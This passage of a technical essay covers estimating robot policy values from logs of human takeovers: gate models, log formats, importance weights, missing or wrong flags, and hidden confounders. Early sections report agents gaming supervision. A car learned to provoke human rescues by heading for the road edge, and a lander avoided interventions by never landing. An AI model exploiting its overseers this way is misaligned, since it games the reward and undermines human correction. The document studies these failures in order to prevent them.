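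To get the right behaviour in both tasks, the designers have to decide which modifications count as part of the environment. If the log for the whisky task records the action the agent chose rather than the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it.

### Provoked rescues

An agent can also gain by causing takeovers. Suppose a robot that drives off a high kerb loses 10, but the operator always takes over in time and completes the delivery for a reward of 1. Driving towards the kerb is then worth 1 under supervision and −10 without it. An agent that learns from the supervised value has no reason to steer away.

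Li and colleagues warn in their work on HACO that its learned values are those of the mixed policy, so the agent may learn to abuse the human's help, for example by heading off the road whenever it is near the edge. To prevent this, HACO penalizes the agent at the first step of a takeover, and the penalty grows with the difference between the agent's action and the human's.

With the cost removed, the car learned to drive straight at the road boundary, and its success rate in tests without a human was 0%, compared with 83% for the full method. With a constant cost of 1 per takeover instead, the car never left its starting point and also scored 0%. Each variant was trained only once.

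The mixture probably isn't the whole explanation. HACO's update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does, which by Langlois and Everitt's argument should keep the human's later actions from affecting the values. But HACO uses no reward from the task. Its only sources of value are a bonus for varied behaviour and an update during takeovers that raises the value of the human's action and lowers that of the agent's, so situations that lead to a takeover get high values.

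Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave takeover steps a bonus so that the robot would explore what the human had shown it. If the robot learns a single set of values, the bonus spreads backwards to the steps before the takeover and rewards the mistakes that caused it. They solve this by learning two sets. One uses only the task reward and supplies the values of next states. The other adds the bonus, but only at the takeover step. In simulation, performance with a single set fell as the bonus grew, but with two sets it was stable over a fifty-fold range.

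### Takeovers as a penalty

Some methods instead treat a takeover as a bad outcome for the agent to avoid. The simplest version gives a reward of −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, so the designers don't have to specify the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses a simulated lunar lander to show how training an agent only to avoid interventions can fail. The supervisor stops the lander if it descends too fast near the ground. The agent learned to stay away from the ground, so it never triggered an intervention but also never landed.

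Their explanation is based on how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. The intervention rate is an average over these visits. Many policies may share the lowest possible rate, and the takeover signal doesn't distinguish between them. Their measure of how informative a supervisor is uses the largest difference in true reward between two such policies. Only the best policy remains if the supervisor objects to every action other than the best one, whereas policies that land and policies that hover forever both remain if the supervisor objects only to a crash.

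Avoiding takeovers fails in a different way at the crossing. Waiting every time is the only policy that the operator never overrides, so by this measure the operator is perfectly informative. But waiting every time is the worst policy available. It earns 0.4, while an agent that always goes would earn 0.76 under the same operator and 1 without an operator. The measure is a good guide only if the supervisor lets the best policy run without taking over, which an overcautious supervisor may not do.

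Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to start from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises the expected discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

Here φ is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω sets how much that distance matters. With a small ω, the method searches for a policy that avoids interventions but otherwise behaves like the prior, and the lander then learned to land.

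The prior has to contain information that the interventions lack. A prior trained on the intervention signal alone succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

Yin and colleagues use takeovers as a penalty more cautiously. Their system predicts the probability of a takeover at the next step and discourages actions that make one likely, but it keeps this prediction out of the reward and the learned values. Their reason is that takeovers reflect the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger, and a penalty in the reward would let those habits affect every value estimate.

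On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a baseline without the predictive model. With the pedal disabled, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for the baseline. There was one operator and one training run for each method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The operator's habits still influence the policy, even if they don't directly alter the values.

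### Whether the gate carries over to a new agent

To estimate the value of an agent alone, we only need to know how the operator behaved while the log was being recorded. To value a new agent under supervision, we also have to predict how the operator will behave in future.

The takeover rate can change while the rule that produces it stays the same. With the veto gate, the rate falls from 40% for the present agent to 25% for the new one only because the new agent proposes "go" less often. Carrying over the old rate as a fixed gate of 0.4 would give b(go) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38 and a value of 0.628, instead of the correct 0.58. This estimate is too high, even though it assumes too many takeovers, because a fixed gate overrides both proposals equally often, whereas the real operator blocks only "go", the action that pays more.

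A gate model that takes the proposed action as input can adjust its predicted intervention rate as the agent's policy changes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses a learned score for each state and proposed action to indicate how likely the human is to intervene. The predicted rate falls as the agent's actions become more like the human's.

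The new agent may also create situations that the old log doesn't contain. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, and Adam stops braking. His rule for taking over hasn't changed, but the cars now keep him in the situation where he is afraid to brake. If Bob's car kept its distance throughout the old log, the log would not show how Adam behaves when it follows closely.

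People may also change their rule for taking over. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how a robot's competence and the readability of its movements affect people's corrections. In *MILE* (2025), participants watched three runs of the robot's initial policy to learn what it could do before supervising it. They then intervened at a rate of around 30–40% throughout, even though the robot was being retrained on their corrections. From the rate alone, we can't tell whether the robot may have improved little or people may have come to expect more of it.

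A modest change in the operator's rule can shift the supervised value by more than the error from using a fixed gate. Suppose the operator at the crossing trusts the more cautious new agent and rejects only a quarter of its "go" proposals instead of half. Then b(go) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.40, and the supervised value is 0.64 instead of 0.58.

The supervisor also has to be the same person, or at least a similar one. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Yin and colleagues caution that their takeover predictor may need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

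These differences can affect which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods with real people and with three simulated gates. A method that adds human corrections to its training data did better with random takeovers, while HG-DAgger did better when poor individual actions triggered them. Only the gate based on recent progress gave the same ranking as the real people. The study had four participants and two simulated tasks, so it doesn't show that the progress gate will work for other robots.

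The human policy h may change as well. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train a machine policy together with a rule for switching between machine and human. They begin with data from humans driving alone, then train with the human and machine sharing control, because switching adds mental load and may make people drive worse in ways that the earlier data can't show. For a new delivery robot, the equivalent is a period of fresh supervised driving, which would show whether the old gate and human policy still fit.

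## What the log records about the takeover

New supervised driving can test a gate model only if the log records who was in control and what the human and the policy each did. Robot-learning systems differ considerably in how much of this they record.

The most detailed logs contain the agent's proposed action at every step, a flag z that marks human control, and the human's action during takeovers. Many logs contain only the flag and the executed action, so the agent's proposal is missing whenever the human was in control. Some contain only the executed action. Others contain the agent's actions and a stop signal, but no human actions.

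With the proposals, we can count how often the operator rejects "go" and how often "wait", which a veto gate requires. With the flag and the executed action, we can estimate the takeover rate in each state and the human policy h. With the executed actions alone, we can estimate only the mixture policy b. A stop log isn't clearly the least informative, because it shows which of the agent's actions led people to intervene, and a log of executed actions doesn't.

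### Formats in use

In HACO, Li and colleagues record the state, the agent's action, the takeover flag and, during takeovers, the human's action. *MILE* records the state, the robot's action, the human's action and the next state. The human's action is blank when nobody took over, so the blank serves as the flag. Neither format includes rewards, so anyone who wants to estimate values from such a log has to add them.

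*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording proposed and executed actions separately during a takeover, along with what triggered it and how the episode ended. It counts an episode as assisted if a human intervened, even if the robot then finished the task alone. The recording format in *Stage 0 — DAgger collection (limb)* comes close to this. It stores the commanded action and the action the policy would have produced in separate files. It also marks each moment as autonomous, paused or correcting, and each episode as a success or a failure.

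Other systems keep the flag but not the proposals. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system for robot arms that labels each step as a demonstration, a robot action or an intervention. The 96-robot project in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives every frame a similar label. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, does too, according to Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*.

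Sometimes the flag is only implicit. HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is a system in which a person corrects a robot arm with a 3D mouse while it learns. It keeps one store for human data and another for everything that happens during training. Takeover steps go into both stores and the agent's own steps only into the training store, so a step is a takeover if it appears in both. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Teegavarapu and colleagues store their bonus for takeover steps separately from the task reward, so any step with a bonus is a takeover.

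Pronovost and colleagues use emergency stops, in which the supervisor presses a button to end the run. Their log contains the state, the agent's action, the next state and whether the supervisor pressed the button.

| Log | Agent's proposal during takeovers | Flag | Human's action | Gap that matters for values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reward |
| *MILE* | Yes | Implied by a blank | Yes | No reward |
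| *Stage 0 — DAgger collection (limb)* | Yes | Yes, with pauses marked | Yes | Outcome only per episode |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Deletes some runs when memory is full |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | No | Yes | Yes | Keeps successful runs |
| LeRobot (Hugging Face) | No | Yes | Yes | By default, keeps only corrections |
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | No | Implied by double storage | Yes | Training batches over-represent takeovers |
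| Q-OIL (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | No | Implied by the bonus | Yes | No flag if the bonus is zero |
| Emergency stops (Pronovost and colleagues) | Up to the stop | Stop signal | No | Nothing after the stop, no task reward |

If a stop log also contained rewards, it could still be used to estimate the agent's value, as long as no action made a stop certain. Runs that continued after a risky action would need extra weight to represent the runs that ended there. If φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop after action a in state s, each later reward is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ(s, a)) for every earlier step. For example, if the operator stops the robot after half of its "go" actions, the rewards that follow the other half are doubled.

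### What the stored data leave out

Most of the gaps in the last column of the table are easy to overlook because they do no harm in the training methods the logs were made for. LeRobot's default mode, for example, saves only the human's corrections, each as a separate episode. These data can be used to estimate the human policy but not the takeover rate. A second mode also records the robot's autonomous operation.

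The log may omit part of the handover. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* describes a procedure in which the operator first pauses the robot, which holds its position while the operator's control arm moves to match it. LeRobot records no frames from the pause until the operator takes control, so the log jumps from the agent's last action to the human's first. This gap matters if the reward depends on time, as it does for a delivery robot.

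Selecting whole runs causes worse problems, because a log of only successful runs can't be used to measure how often any policy fails. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, compared five ways of deleting old data and found that deleting the runs with the fewest interventions worked best for training. On one task, this cut more than 3,000 runs to 500 without hurting the policy. But the takeover rate in the remaining runs is higher than the operator's actual rate.

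The takeover rate has to be calculated from the full log, because training batches can distort it in the same way. HIL-SERL draws half of each batch from the store of human data and half from the training store. If people controlled a quarter of the steps in training, their steps would make up 62.5% of the batches.

Finally, computing importance weights requires the agent's action probabilities at the time of each step, and these change as the agent learns. The HACO, MILE and Q-OIL records contain actions but not their probabilities, so the log's owner also has to save each version of the policy. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a dataset of human takeovers of a simulated robot, avoids this problem because all its data come from a single saved version of the policy.

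### Controller weights and mixture weights

Suppose the log has the flag, the gate depends only on the state, and we want the value of the agent alone. We can weight each step in two natural ways. The controller weight divides π by the policy of whoever was in control, so it is π/π = 1 on the agent's steps and π/h on the human's. The mixture weight is π/b on every step.

To compare them, take all the steps with a particular state and executed action. By Bayes' rule, the human controlled a share g·h/b of them and the agent a share (1 − g)·π/b. The average controller weight over these steps is therefore

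[(1 − g)·π/b]·1 + [g·h/b]·(π/h) = (π/b)·[(1 − g) + g] = π/b

which is the mixture weight. In other words, the mixture weight is the conditional mean of the controller weight, given the state and action. If the reward depends on the state and action but not on who chose the action, replacing the controller weight by its mean leaves the expected weighted reward unchanged. Both weights are therefore unbiased.

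The mixture weight varies less because it removes the differences between steps that have the same state and action. The law of total variance gives the exact amount:

Var(controller weight · r) = Var(mixture weight · r) + E[r² · Var(controller weight | s, a)]

The last term can't be negative. It is zero only if the controller weight never varies among steps that have the same state, the same action and a nonzero reward.

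At the crossing with the state-only gate of 0.25, the controller weight is 4 for the operator's "go", 0.25 for the operator's "wait", and 1 for either action by the agent. The mixture weight is 0.8/0.65 = 1.23 for "go" and 0.2/0.35 = 0.57 for "wait". Both sets of weights give 0.88 on average, but the variance per step is 0.65 with controller weights and 0.23 with mixture weights, so controller weights need nearly three times as many crossings for the same precision. Almost all the extra variance comes from the operator's "go" actions, which make up 5% of steps but each have a weight of 4.

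The gap grows when weights multiply over a trajectory. After ten steps in the same situation, the product of the controller weights has a variance of 86, compared with 1.6 for the mixture weights. The proof still holds for the product because, when the gate depends only on the state, who controlled one step is independent of who controlled another, given the states and actions.

This last step fails if the gate depends on the previous controller. The conditional mean is then the agent's probability of the whole action sequence divided by the probability of that sequence summed over every possible pattern of control.

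Controller weights have the advantage of not requiring g, but they do require h, which we would usually have to estimate from the takeover steps. They also require the human to have some chance of taking every action the agent might take. If the operator never chose "go" after taking over, the controller-weighted average would be 0.68 instead of 0.88, because no takeover would show the reward for "go". Mixture weights would still give 0.88, because the agent's steps include examples of "go".

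Controller weights also require the gate to ignore the agent's proposal. With the veto gate, the agent goes in only two thirds of the steps where it keeps control, so a weight of 1 on those steps is wrong and the controller-weighted average is 0.832. To correct it, we would need the rejection probabilities, and the method would lose its one advantage. Mixture weights give 0.88 with either gate as long as b is right. We can compute b from g, h and π or, in states that recur often, estimate it by counting the executed actions.

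### Lessons from logs with several policies

The agent and the human resemble two separate logging policies, a case that researchers have studied for recommender systems and advertising. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) starts from an earlier result by Agarwal and colleagues, who compared three estimators. Two use the weights above. The third averages separate estimates from each policy's data, with more weight on those that vary less.

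Mixture weights and the precision-weighted average never do worse than plain controller weights, but which of the two is better depends on the case. At the crossing, the estimate from the agent's steps has a variance of 0.06 per step, and the estimate from the operator's steps has a variance of 2.4. The precision-weighted average gives the operator's estimate almost no weight, and its variance per logged step is 0.08, well below the 0.23 for mixture weights.

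If we swap the rewards, so that waiting has a reward of 1 and going has a reward of 0.4, the ranking reverses. The estimate has a variance of 0.001 with the mixture weights, compared with 0.07 for the precision-weighted average. The weighted rewards are nearly equal (1.23 × 0.4 = 0.49 for going and 0.57 × 1 = 0.57 for waiting), so the estimate hardly depends on how often each action occurs in the log.

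Kallus and colleagues resolve the dilemma with a prediction q(s, a) of the reward. Their estimator is the average over the log of

(π/b)·(r − q(s, a)) + Σₐ′ π(a′ | s)·q(s, a′)

If the prediction is accurate, the weights multiply only the remaining noise. With the true expected reward as q, this estimator provably has the lowest variance in a broad class that includes the three above. If the crossing's rewards had random noise with variance σ², an accurate q would give a variance per step of 1.10σ² for mixture weights, 1.21σ² for a precision-weighted average and 1.56σ² for controller weights.

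Letting the estimator weight steps differently depending on which policy logged them doesn't change the minimum variance. So if we know b and can predict rewards well, the flag doesn't improve the estimate of the agent's value. It is useful for finding b and for answering questions about the supervised system.

The analogy with separate loggers is limited because Kallus and colleagues assume that each policy contributes a fixed number of steps, while the number of takeovers is usually random. If the operator took control at exactly every fourth crossing, the variance with mixture weights would be 0.16 instead of 0.23, because the number of takeovers would no longer vary.

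Control also switches between human and machine within a trajectory. *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Lai, Zou and Song, 2020) extends the precision-weighted average to trajectories, but each of its trajectories comes from a single policy. The method reduced the error in a simulated recommender system with five policies. With one policy it did worse than the standard estimators, because it uses half of the data to estimate variances. In a takeover log, a delivery of only ten steps has 1,024 possible patterns of control. Separate estimates for each pattern would rarely have enough data, so I think mixture weights are the better starting point.

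### When the flag is missing

Now suppose the log contains only states, executed actions and rewards. We know π because we have the agent, and we know b from counting. With a state-only gate, we can solve the mixture formula for the human policy:

h(a | s) = [b(a | s) − (1 − g)·π(a | s)] / g

Any g that makes all these probabilities nonnegative fits the log perfectly. They always add up to 1, so the only condition is that (1 − g)·π can't exceed b for any action. This gives

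g ≥ 1 − minₐ b(a | s)/π(a | s)

At the crossing, b/π is 0.65/0.8 = 0.81 for "go" and 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 for "wait", so any takeover probability from 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to 1 fits the log. The operator could take over 19% of the time and always wait, or control every step and go 65% of the time. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

The table shows four of these possibilities. The last column gives the supervised value of a new agent that proposes "go" half the time.

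| Takeover probability g | Operator's probability of "go" | New agent's supervised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0.644 |
| 0.25 (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.655 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.790 |

The present agent's value without the supervisor is 0.88 in every row, because the mixture weights depend on b and not on how b divides between the two controllers. The missing flag therefore doesn't matter if the supervisor is going to leave. But if a new agent will work with the same supervisor, a log without the flag only narrows that agent's value to a wide range.

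The lower limit of 0.19 is still useful if the operator's decision to take over doesn't depend on the proposed action, because it shows that the operator controlled at least 19% of the steps. An operator who can respond to the proposed action could have controlled fewer. Rejecting 19% of the "go" proposals, and always waiting after taking over, would explain the log with takeovers on only 15% of steps.

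A second agent can settle the question. Suppose the operator supervises both agents in the same state, with the same gate and the same human policy. Subtracting one mixture from the other removes h:

b₁ − b₂ = (1 − g)·(π₁ − π₂)

The present agent proposes "go" 80% of the time and the new one 50%, a difference of 30 points. If switching to the new agent lowers the share of executed "go" actions from 65% to 42.5%, a drop of 22.5 points, then the agent keeps control on 22.5/30 = 75% of steps and the operator takes over on the other 25% (g = 0.25). This calculation is valid only if the operator treats both agents alike, which people often don't do.

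### Inferring a hidden gate

Expectation-maximisation is the usual method for fitting a model with a hidden variable. It starts with a guess for g and h and uses it to compute b and the probability that the human controlled each step, which is g·h/b for the executed action. It then re-estimates g and h, weighting each step by this probability, and repeats until the estimates settle.

Each round fits the log at least as well as the last, but the method may not find the true gate. At the crossing, if we start with g = 0.5 and the correct h(go) = 0.2, the estimates settle at g = 0.37 and h(go) = 0.40. If we start with 0.5 for both, the estimates don't change. Both answers fit the log perfectly, and the starting guess alone determines which one the method returns.

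Fixing h in advance, for example from demonstrations in which the person drives alone, can give a unique answer. At the crossing, g is then (0.8 − 0.65)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25. But people may act differently when they take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the robot would take 3.2 times as long on average to reach its goal after a human action in a takeover as after the best possible action, and 1.9 times as long after an action in a demonstration. If the operator went 30% of the time in demonstrations instead of 20%, the estimate of g would be 0.30.

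A model of why the human takes over can also restrict the possibilities. In *MILE*, the probability of a takeover rises with how much better the human's preferred action is than what they expect the robot to do, minus a constant c for the effort of taking over. This ties the gate to the human policy, so the two can't vary independently. *MILE* fits its model to logs that flag the takeovers. Without the flag, the result would depend heavily on c, which the experimenters set by hand.

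Hidden Markov models use the order of the steps to infer who was in control. They treat the controller as an unobserved state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities, and they assume that each action depends only on the current controller and the recorded situation. A forward and a backward pass through the log give the probability of human control at each step, and expectation-maximisation uses these probabilities to update the model's parameters.

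Persistence is what makes this possible. Take the operator who takes over with probability 0.1 per step and hands back with probability 0.3, while the robot waits in unchanged traffic. "Go" makes up 65% of actions overall but 71% of the actions that follow a "go", because the same side is probably still in control. The covariance between actions k steps apart is

g·(1 − g)·(π(go) − h(go))²·λᵏ, with λ = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6

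In a long log, this covariance is 0.0405 for neighbouring steps and 0.0243 for steps two apart. Their ratio gives λ = 0.6, and dividing 0.0405 by 0.6 gives g·(1 − g)·(π(go) − h(go))² = 0.0675. The gap between π and b is g·(π(go) − h(go)) = 0.15. Dividing 0.0675 by 0.15² gives (1 − g)/g = 3, so the takeover rate g is 0.25, which we can calculate from the log without a flag.

This calculation works only if every run of similar actions is due to who is in control. If the operator decided afresh at each step, λ would be zero, the covariance would vanish and the calculation would be impossible. A worse problem arises if the agent's own actions come in runs, because the model then wrongly attributes those runs to takeovers. Modern robot policies often plan several actions at once, and the base policy that Teegavarapu and colleagues use for two-armed robots plans 32. An unlogged change in traffic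 would have a similar effect.

Option discovery looks for options, or temporary sub-policies, in unlabelled trajectories. It might pick out the takeovers, but an algorithm that looks for two sub-policies may instead separate how the robot drives on main streets from how it drives near schools. Fixing one sub-policy to the known agent policy helps, because the other then has to fit the behaviour that the agent wouldn't have produced. This still doesn't show that a person caused that behaviour, rather than a faulty motor or an automatic brake.

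Takeovers are hard to predict even when they are visible in the log. On held-out data, the best of the three gate models that Teegavarapu and colleagues compared identified 61% of the takeover steps, but only 17.5% of the steps it labelled as takeovers were correct. I would therefore treat a gate inferred without a takeover flag as a hypothesis, and test it on a short period of driving in which takeovers are flagged.

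### Flags that are wrong

A flag can also be wrong, particularly near the start or end of a takeover. Some errors come from how people interpret the flag. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react, so they put the 15 steps before each takeover into a separate class and ignored them in training. That is sensible if the robot is supposed to imitate good behaviour, but the agent controlled those steps, so they still have z = 0 for the mixture policy.

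Hardware can cause errors at the end of a takeover, as with the household robots whose takeovers continue after the operator lets go. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains only on blocks in which the human supplied every action, which reduces the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around the switch. Value estimation can't simply leave out the steps around the switch, because a trajectory's weight must include a factor for each one.

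Errors in the flag affect the two kinds of weight differently. Suppose we know the true h, but the flag at the crossing wrongly marks a tenth of the agent's steps as human. An agent's "go" then sometimes gets a controller weight of 4 instead of 1, and the estimated value rises from 0.88 to 1.06, more than the best action's reward. If we estimate h from the flagged steps, the error cancels, because the estimate describes those steps correctly, whoever controlled them. Mixture weights are also correct if we estimate both g and h from the same faulty flags.

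Missed takeovers are worse because they break both methods' assumption that unflagged steps follow π. If the flag misses a fifth of the human's steps, the estimated value falls to 0.86 with controller weights and 0.85 with mixture weights. Counting the executed actions to find b still gives 0.88, because the count doesn't use the flag. Where states recur often enough, this count is a good check on a b built from g and h.

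Logged proposals provide another check. If the executed action differs from the agent's proposal on an unflagged step, the human was probably in control. At the crossing, this check would identify 68% of the missed steps. In the rest, the human did what the agent proposed.

If we know the flag's error rates, we can treat it as evidence instead of fact. In the example where the flag wrongly marks a tenth of the agent's steps, a flagged "wait" has a 93% chance of being the operator's, but a flagged "go" has only a 45% chance, because the agent chooses "go" much more often. A hidden Markov model can include the faulty flag as a second observation alongside the action. A single flagged "go" in a long run of unflagged steps would then probably be an error. Neighbouring steps help less at the edges of a real takeover, where the human acted on one side and the agent on the other.

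## Ignorability: whether the recorded state explains the takeover

A value estimate can be wrong even if the log correctly records every takeover, proposal and action probability. The operator may have taken over because of something the log doesn't contain, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, and that pedestrian also determines whether "go" would have been a mistake. Ignorability assumes that no such unrecorded factor affects both the takeover and the outcome.

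### The condition for one step and for a whole delivery

Let r(a) be the reward that executing action a would bring at this step, and s′(a) the state it would lead to. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Every visit to the crossing has both an r(go) and an r(wait), but the log can show only one of them. The gate is ignorable if, among steps with the same recorded state, the takeover is independent of the potential outcomes:

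{r(a), s′(a)} ⊥ z | s, for every action a

At the crossing, this implies that "go" would have produced the same average reward in cases where the operator took over as in cases where the robot kept control.

With a veto gate, the condition has to hold given both the state and the proposal. The operator can react strongly to the proposal without violating it, because the agent draws the proposal from π(· | s), so the proposal carries no information about the road beyond what is in s. This assumes that the log contains everything the agent saw. If the agent acts on camera images and the log keeps only a summary of them, the agent's choices can carry unlogged information too.

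Importance weights on executed actions require the executed action to be independent of the potential outcomes, given s. An ignorable gate alone does not guarantee this. For example, an operator who takes over at scheduled spot checks has an ignorable gate, but once in control they may act on something they see on the road that s does not record. The requirement is met if the gate is ignorable and the human's choice of action after a takeover also carries no further information about the potential outcomes.

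*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) defines sequential ignorability for whole trajectories. At every step, given the recorded history, the action must be independent of all the rewards and states that could follow under every possible sequence of later actions. A gate that depends on logged history can meet this condition if the weights take the same history into account.

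### From ignorability to an unbiased value

The argument for importance weighting at a single step is a chain of equalities, starting from the value of the agent alone. Each equality after the first line needs a premise:

Σₐ π(a | s) · E[r(a) | s]

= Σₐ π(a | s) · E[r(a) | s, executed action a]  (the log holds everything that affects both the action and the outcome)

= Σₐ π(a | s) · E[r | s, executed action a]  (an action has the same effect whoever executes it)

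= E[(π(a | s) / b(a | s)) · r | s]  (the agent's actions occur in the log)

The premise most likely to fail is that the log is complete. Namkoong and colleagues consider this almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Clinicians, for example, act on a patient's appearance, which records rarely include. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a driving example in which unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both the driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Such a variable is called a confounder.

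Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, point out that uncertainty about hidden confounders doesn't shrink as the sample grows, though it may shrink if someone measures the missing variables. They advise identifying the exact moment of the decision and asking what the decision-maker knew then. This is easier to establish for a remote operator than for a safety driver. A remote operator knows little about the crossing beyond what is on the screen, so saving the video feed saves most of what they could have reacted to. A safety driver can also hear a siren, feel the road surface and catch a pedestrian's eye.

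The moment of the decision also matters because the state must be recorded before the operator acts. If the log records the robot's speed just after the operator has touched the brake, the "state" already contains an effect of the takeover. Steps with the same recorded speed can then have had different speeds when the operator decided whether to take over.

The premise that an action has the same effect whoever executes it can fail, because an operator's "go" may be a slow creep into the road and the robot's "go" a steady roll. Gutman and colleagues list this premise among the standard assumptions, as the requirement that a treatment doesn't come in different versions with different results. Splitting "go" into a slow and a fast version would restore the premise, but the log would then need enough examples of each. The same assumption also rules out effects of one case on another. An operator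 who watches five robots leaves four of them unwatched while driving the fifth, so a takeover of one robot can change what happens to the rest.

### The hidden pedestrian

Suppose that on 20% of visits to the crossing, a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van. The robot's sensors don't detect the pedestrian, and the log doesn't record them. The operator can see the pedestrian and takes over with probability 0.9 when one is there and 0.1 otherwise, whatever the robot proposes. Once in control, the operator goes 20% of the time, as before.

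| | Pedestrian (20% of visits) | No pedestrian (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "go" | −4 | 1 |
| Reward for "wait" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a takeover | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the executed action is "go" | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 |

On average, "go" is worth 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0. The agent alone therefore averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, less than the 0.4 a robot would average by always waiting.

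Estimated from the log, b(go | s) is 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.644, which is exactly the probability of "go" in the recorded state. But a pedestrian was present at only 8% of the logged "go" actions (0.052 out of 0.644), so those actions average 0.60 instead of 0. Weighting by the exact b gives the agent a value of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Ignoring the operator's steps and using only the robot's gives a worse estimate. A pedestrian was present on only 2.7% of the steps the robot controlled, so its "go" actions average 0.86 and the estimate rises to 0.77.

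The logged rewards average 0.53, which is the correct value of the current agent under supervision. Removing the supervisor would reduce the value to 0.08. The weighted estimate is 0.56, however, so someone who compared it with the logged average would wrongly conclude that the robot does slightly better without its supervisor.

### Why the error flatters the agent

Let u stand for the hidden factor. Among the logged steps with action a, each value of u appears in proportion to its frequency times b(a | s, u). The average logged reward for a is therefore E[b(a | s, u) · r(a, u)] / b(a | s), where the average E is over u. Subtracting the true mean E[r(a, u)] leaves the error:

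Cov(b(a | s, u), r(a, u)) / b(a | s)

For "go" at the crossing, this is 0.384/0.644 = 0.60. The error is positive because "go" happens mostly when it is safe, as a good supervisor should ensure. The log therefore tends to overstate the robot's performance more when the supervisor is better at spotting danger.

Supervisors with other motives can produce the opposite error. An operator in a hurry might take over when the road is clear and leave the awkward crossings to the robot. If we swap the two takeover probabilities, the robot's own steps give an estimate of −1.89.

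A confounded gate is harmless if the hidden factor affects takeovers but not outcomes, because the covariance in the formula is then zero. An operator who intervenes more when bored leaves the estimate unbiased, as long as boredom isn't more common on quiet streets. Trust in the robot may or may not bias the estimate. Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describe a household robot with an optional "following" feature. People who trust robots are more likely to turn it on, and may also be more engaged with the robot whatever it does. An operator's trust would similarly bias the estimate if wary operators were on duty on the difficult routes.

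The covariance is also zero if the hidden factor affects outcomes but not the executed action. That happens when the human, once in control, chooses actions with the same probabilities as the agent.

Even with the pedestrian, the average logged reward correctly estimates the value of the present supervised system. Weighting the logged proposals also works for a new agent under the same supervision, because the robot draws its proposals without information about the pedestrian. For a new agent that proposes "go" half the time, weighting the proposals gives the correct value, 0.42, while weighting the executed actions gives 0.48.

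### Two routes for the hidden information

A more careful operator than the one above would never go when a pedestrian is present, and might go 25% of the time otherwise. Hidden information would then affect the log through both the takeover and the operator's choice of action. The table gives the estimated value of the agent alone for each combination of these two effects. Where takeovers don't depend on the pedestrian, they happen at random on 26% of visits, the average rate in the other rows.

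| Takeover depends on the pedestrian | Operator's action depends on the pedestrian | Agent's steps only | Controller weights | Mixture weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Controller weights, which divide π by the policy of whoever was in control, give the right answer when only the takeover depends on the pedestrian. Within each controller's steps, the action then does not depend on the pedestrian, so the weights correct each group of steps separately, and the two groups together contain the right share of pedestrians. Mixture weights pool the "go" actions of both controllers, which is valid only if those actions have the same expected reward.

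With scheduled spot checks, the robot's own steps are a fair sample, so we can leave out the operator's. But in the last row, which is the most realistic case, all three methods overestimate the agent's value by about 0.7.

### Adding the missing variable

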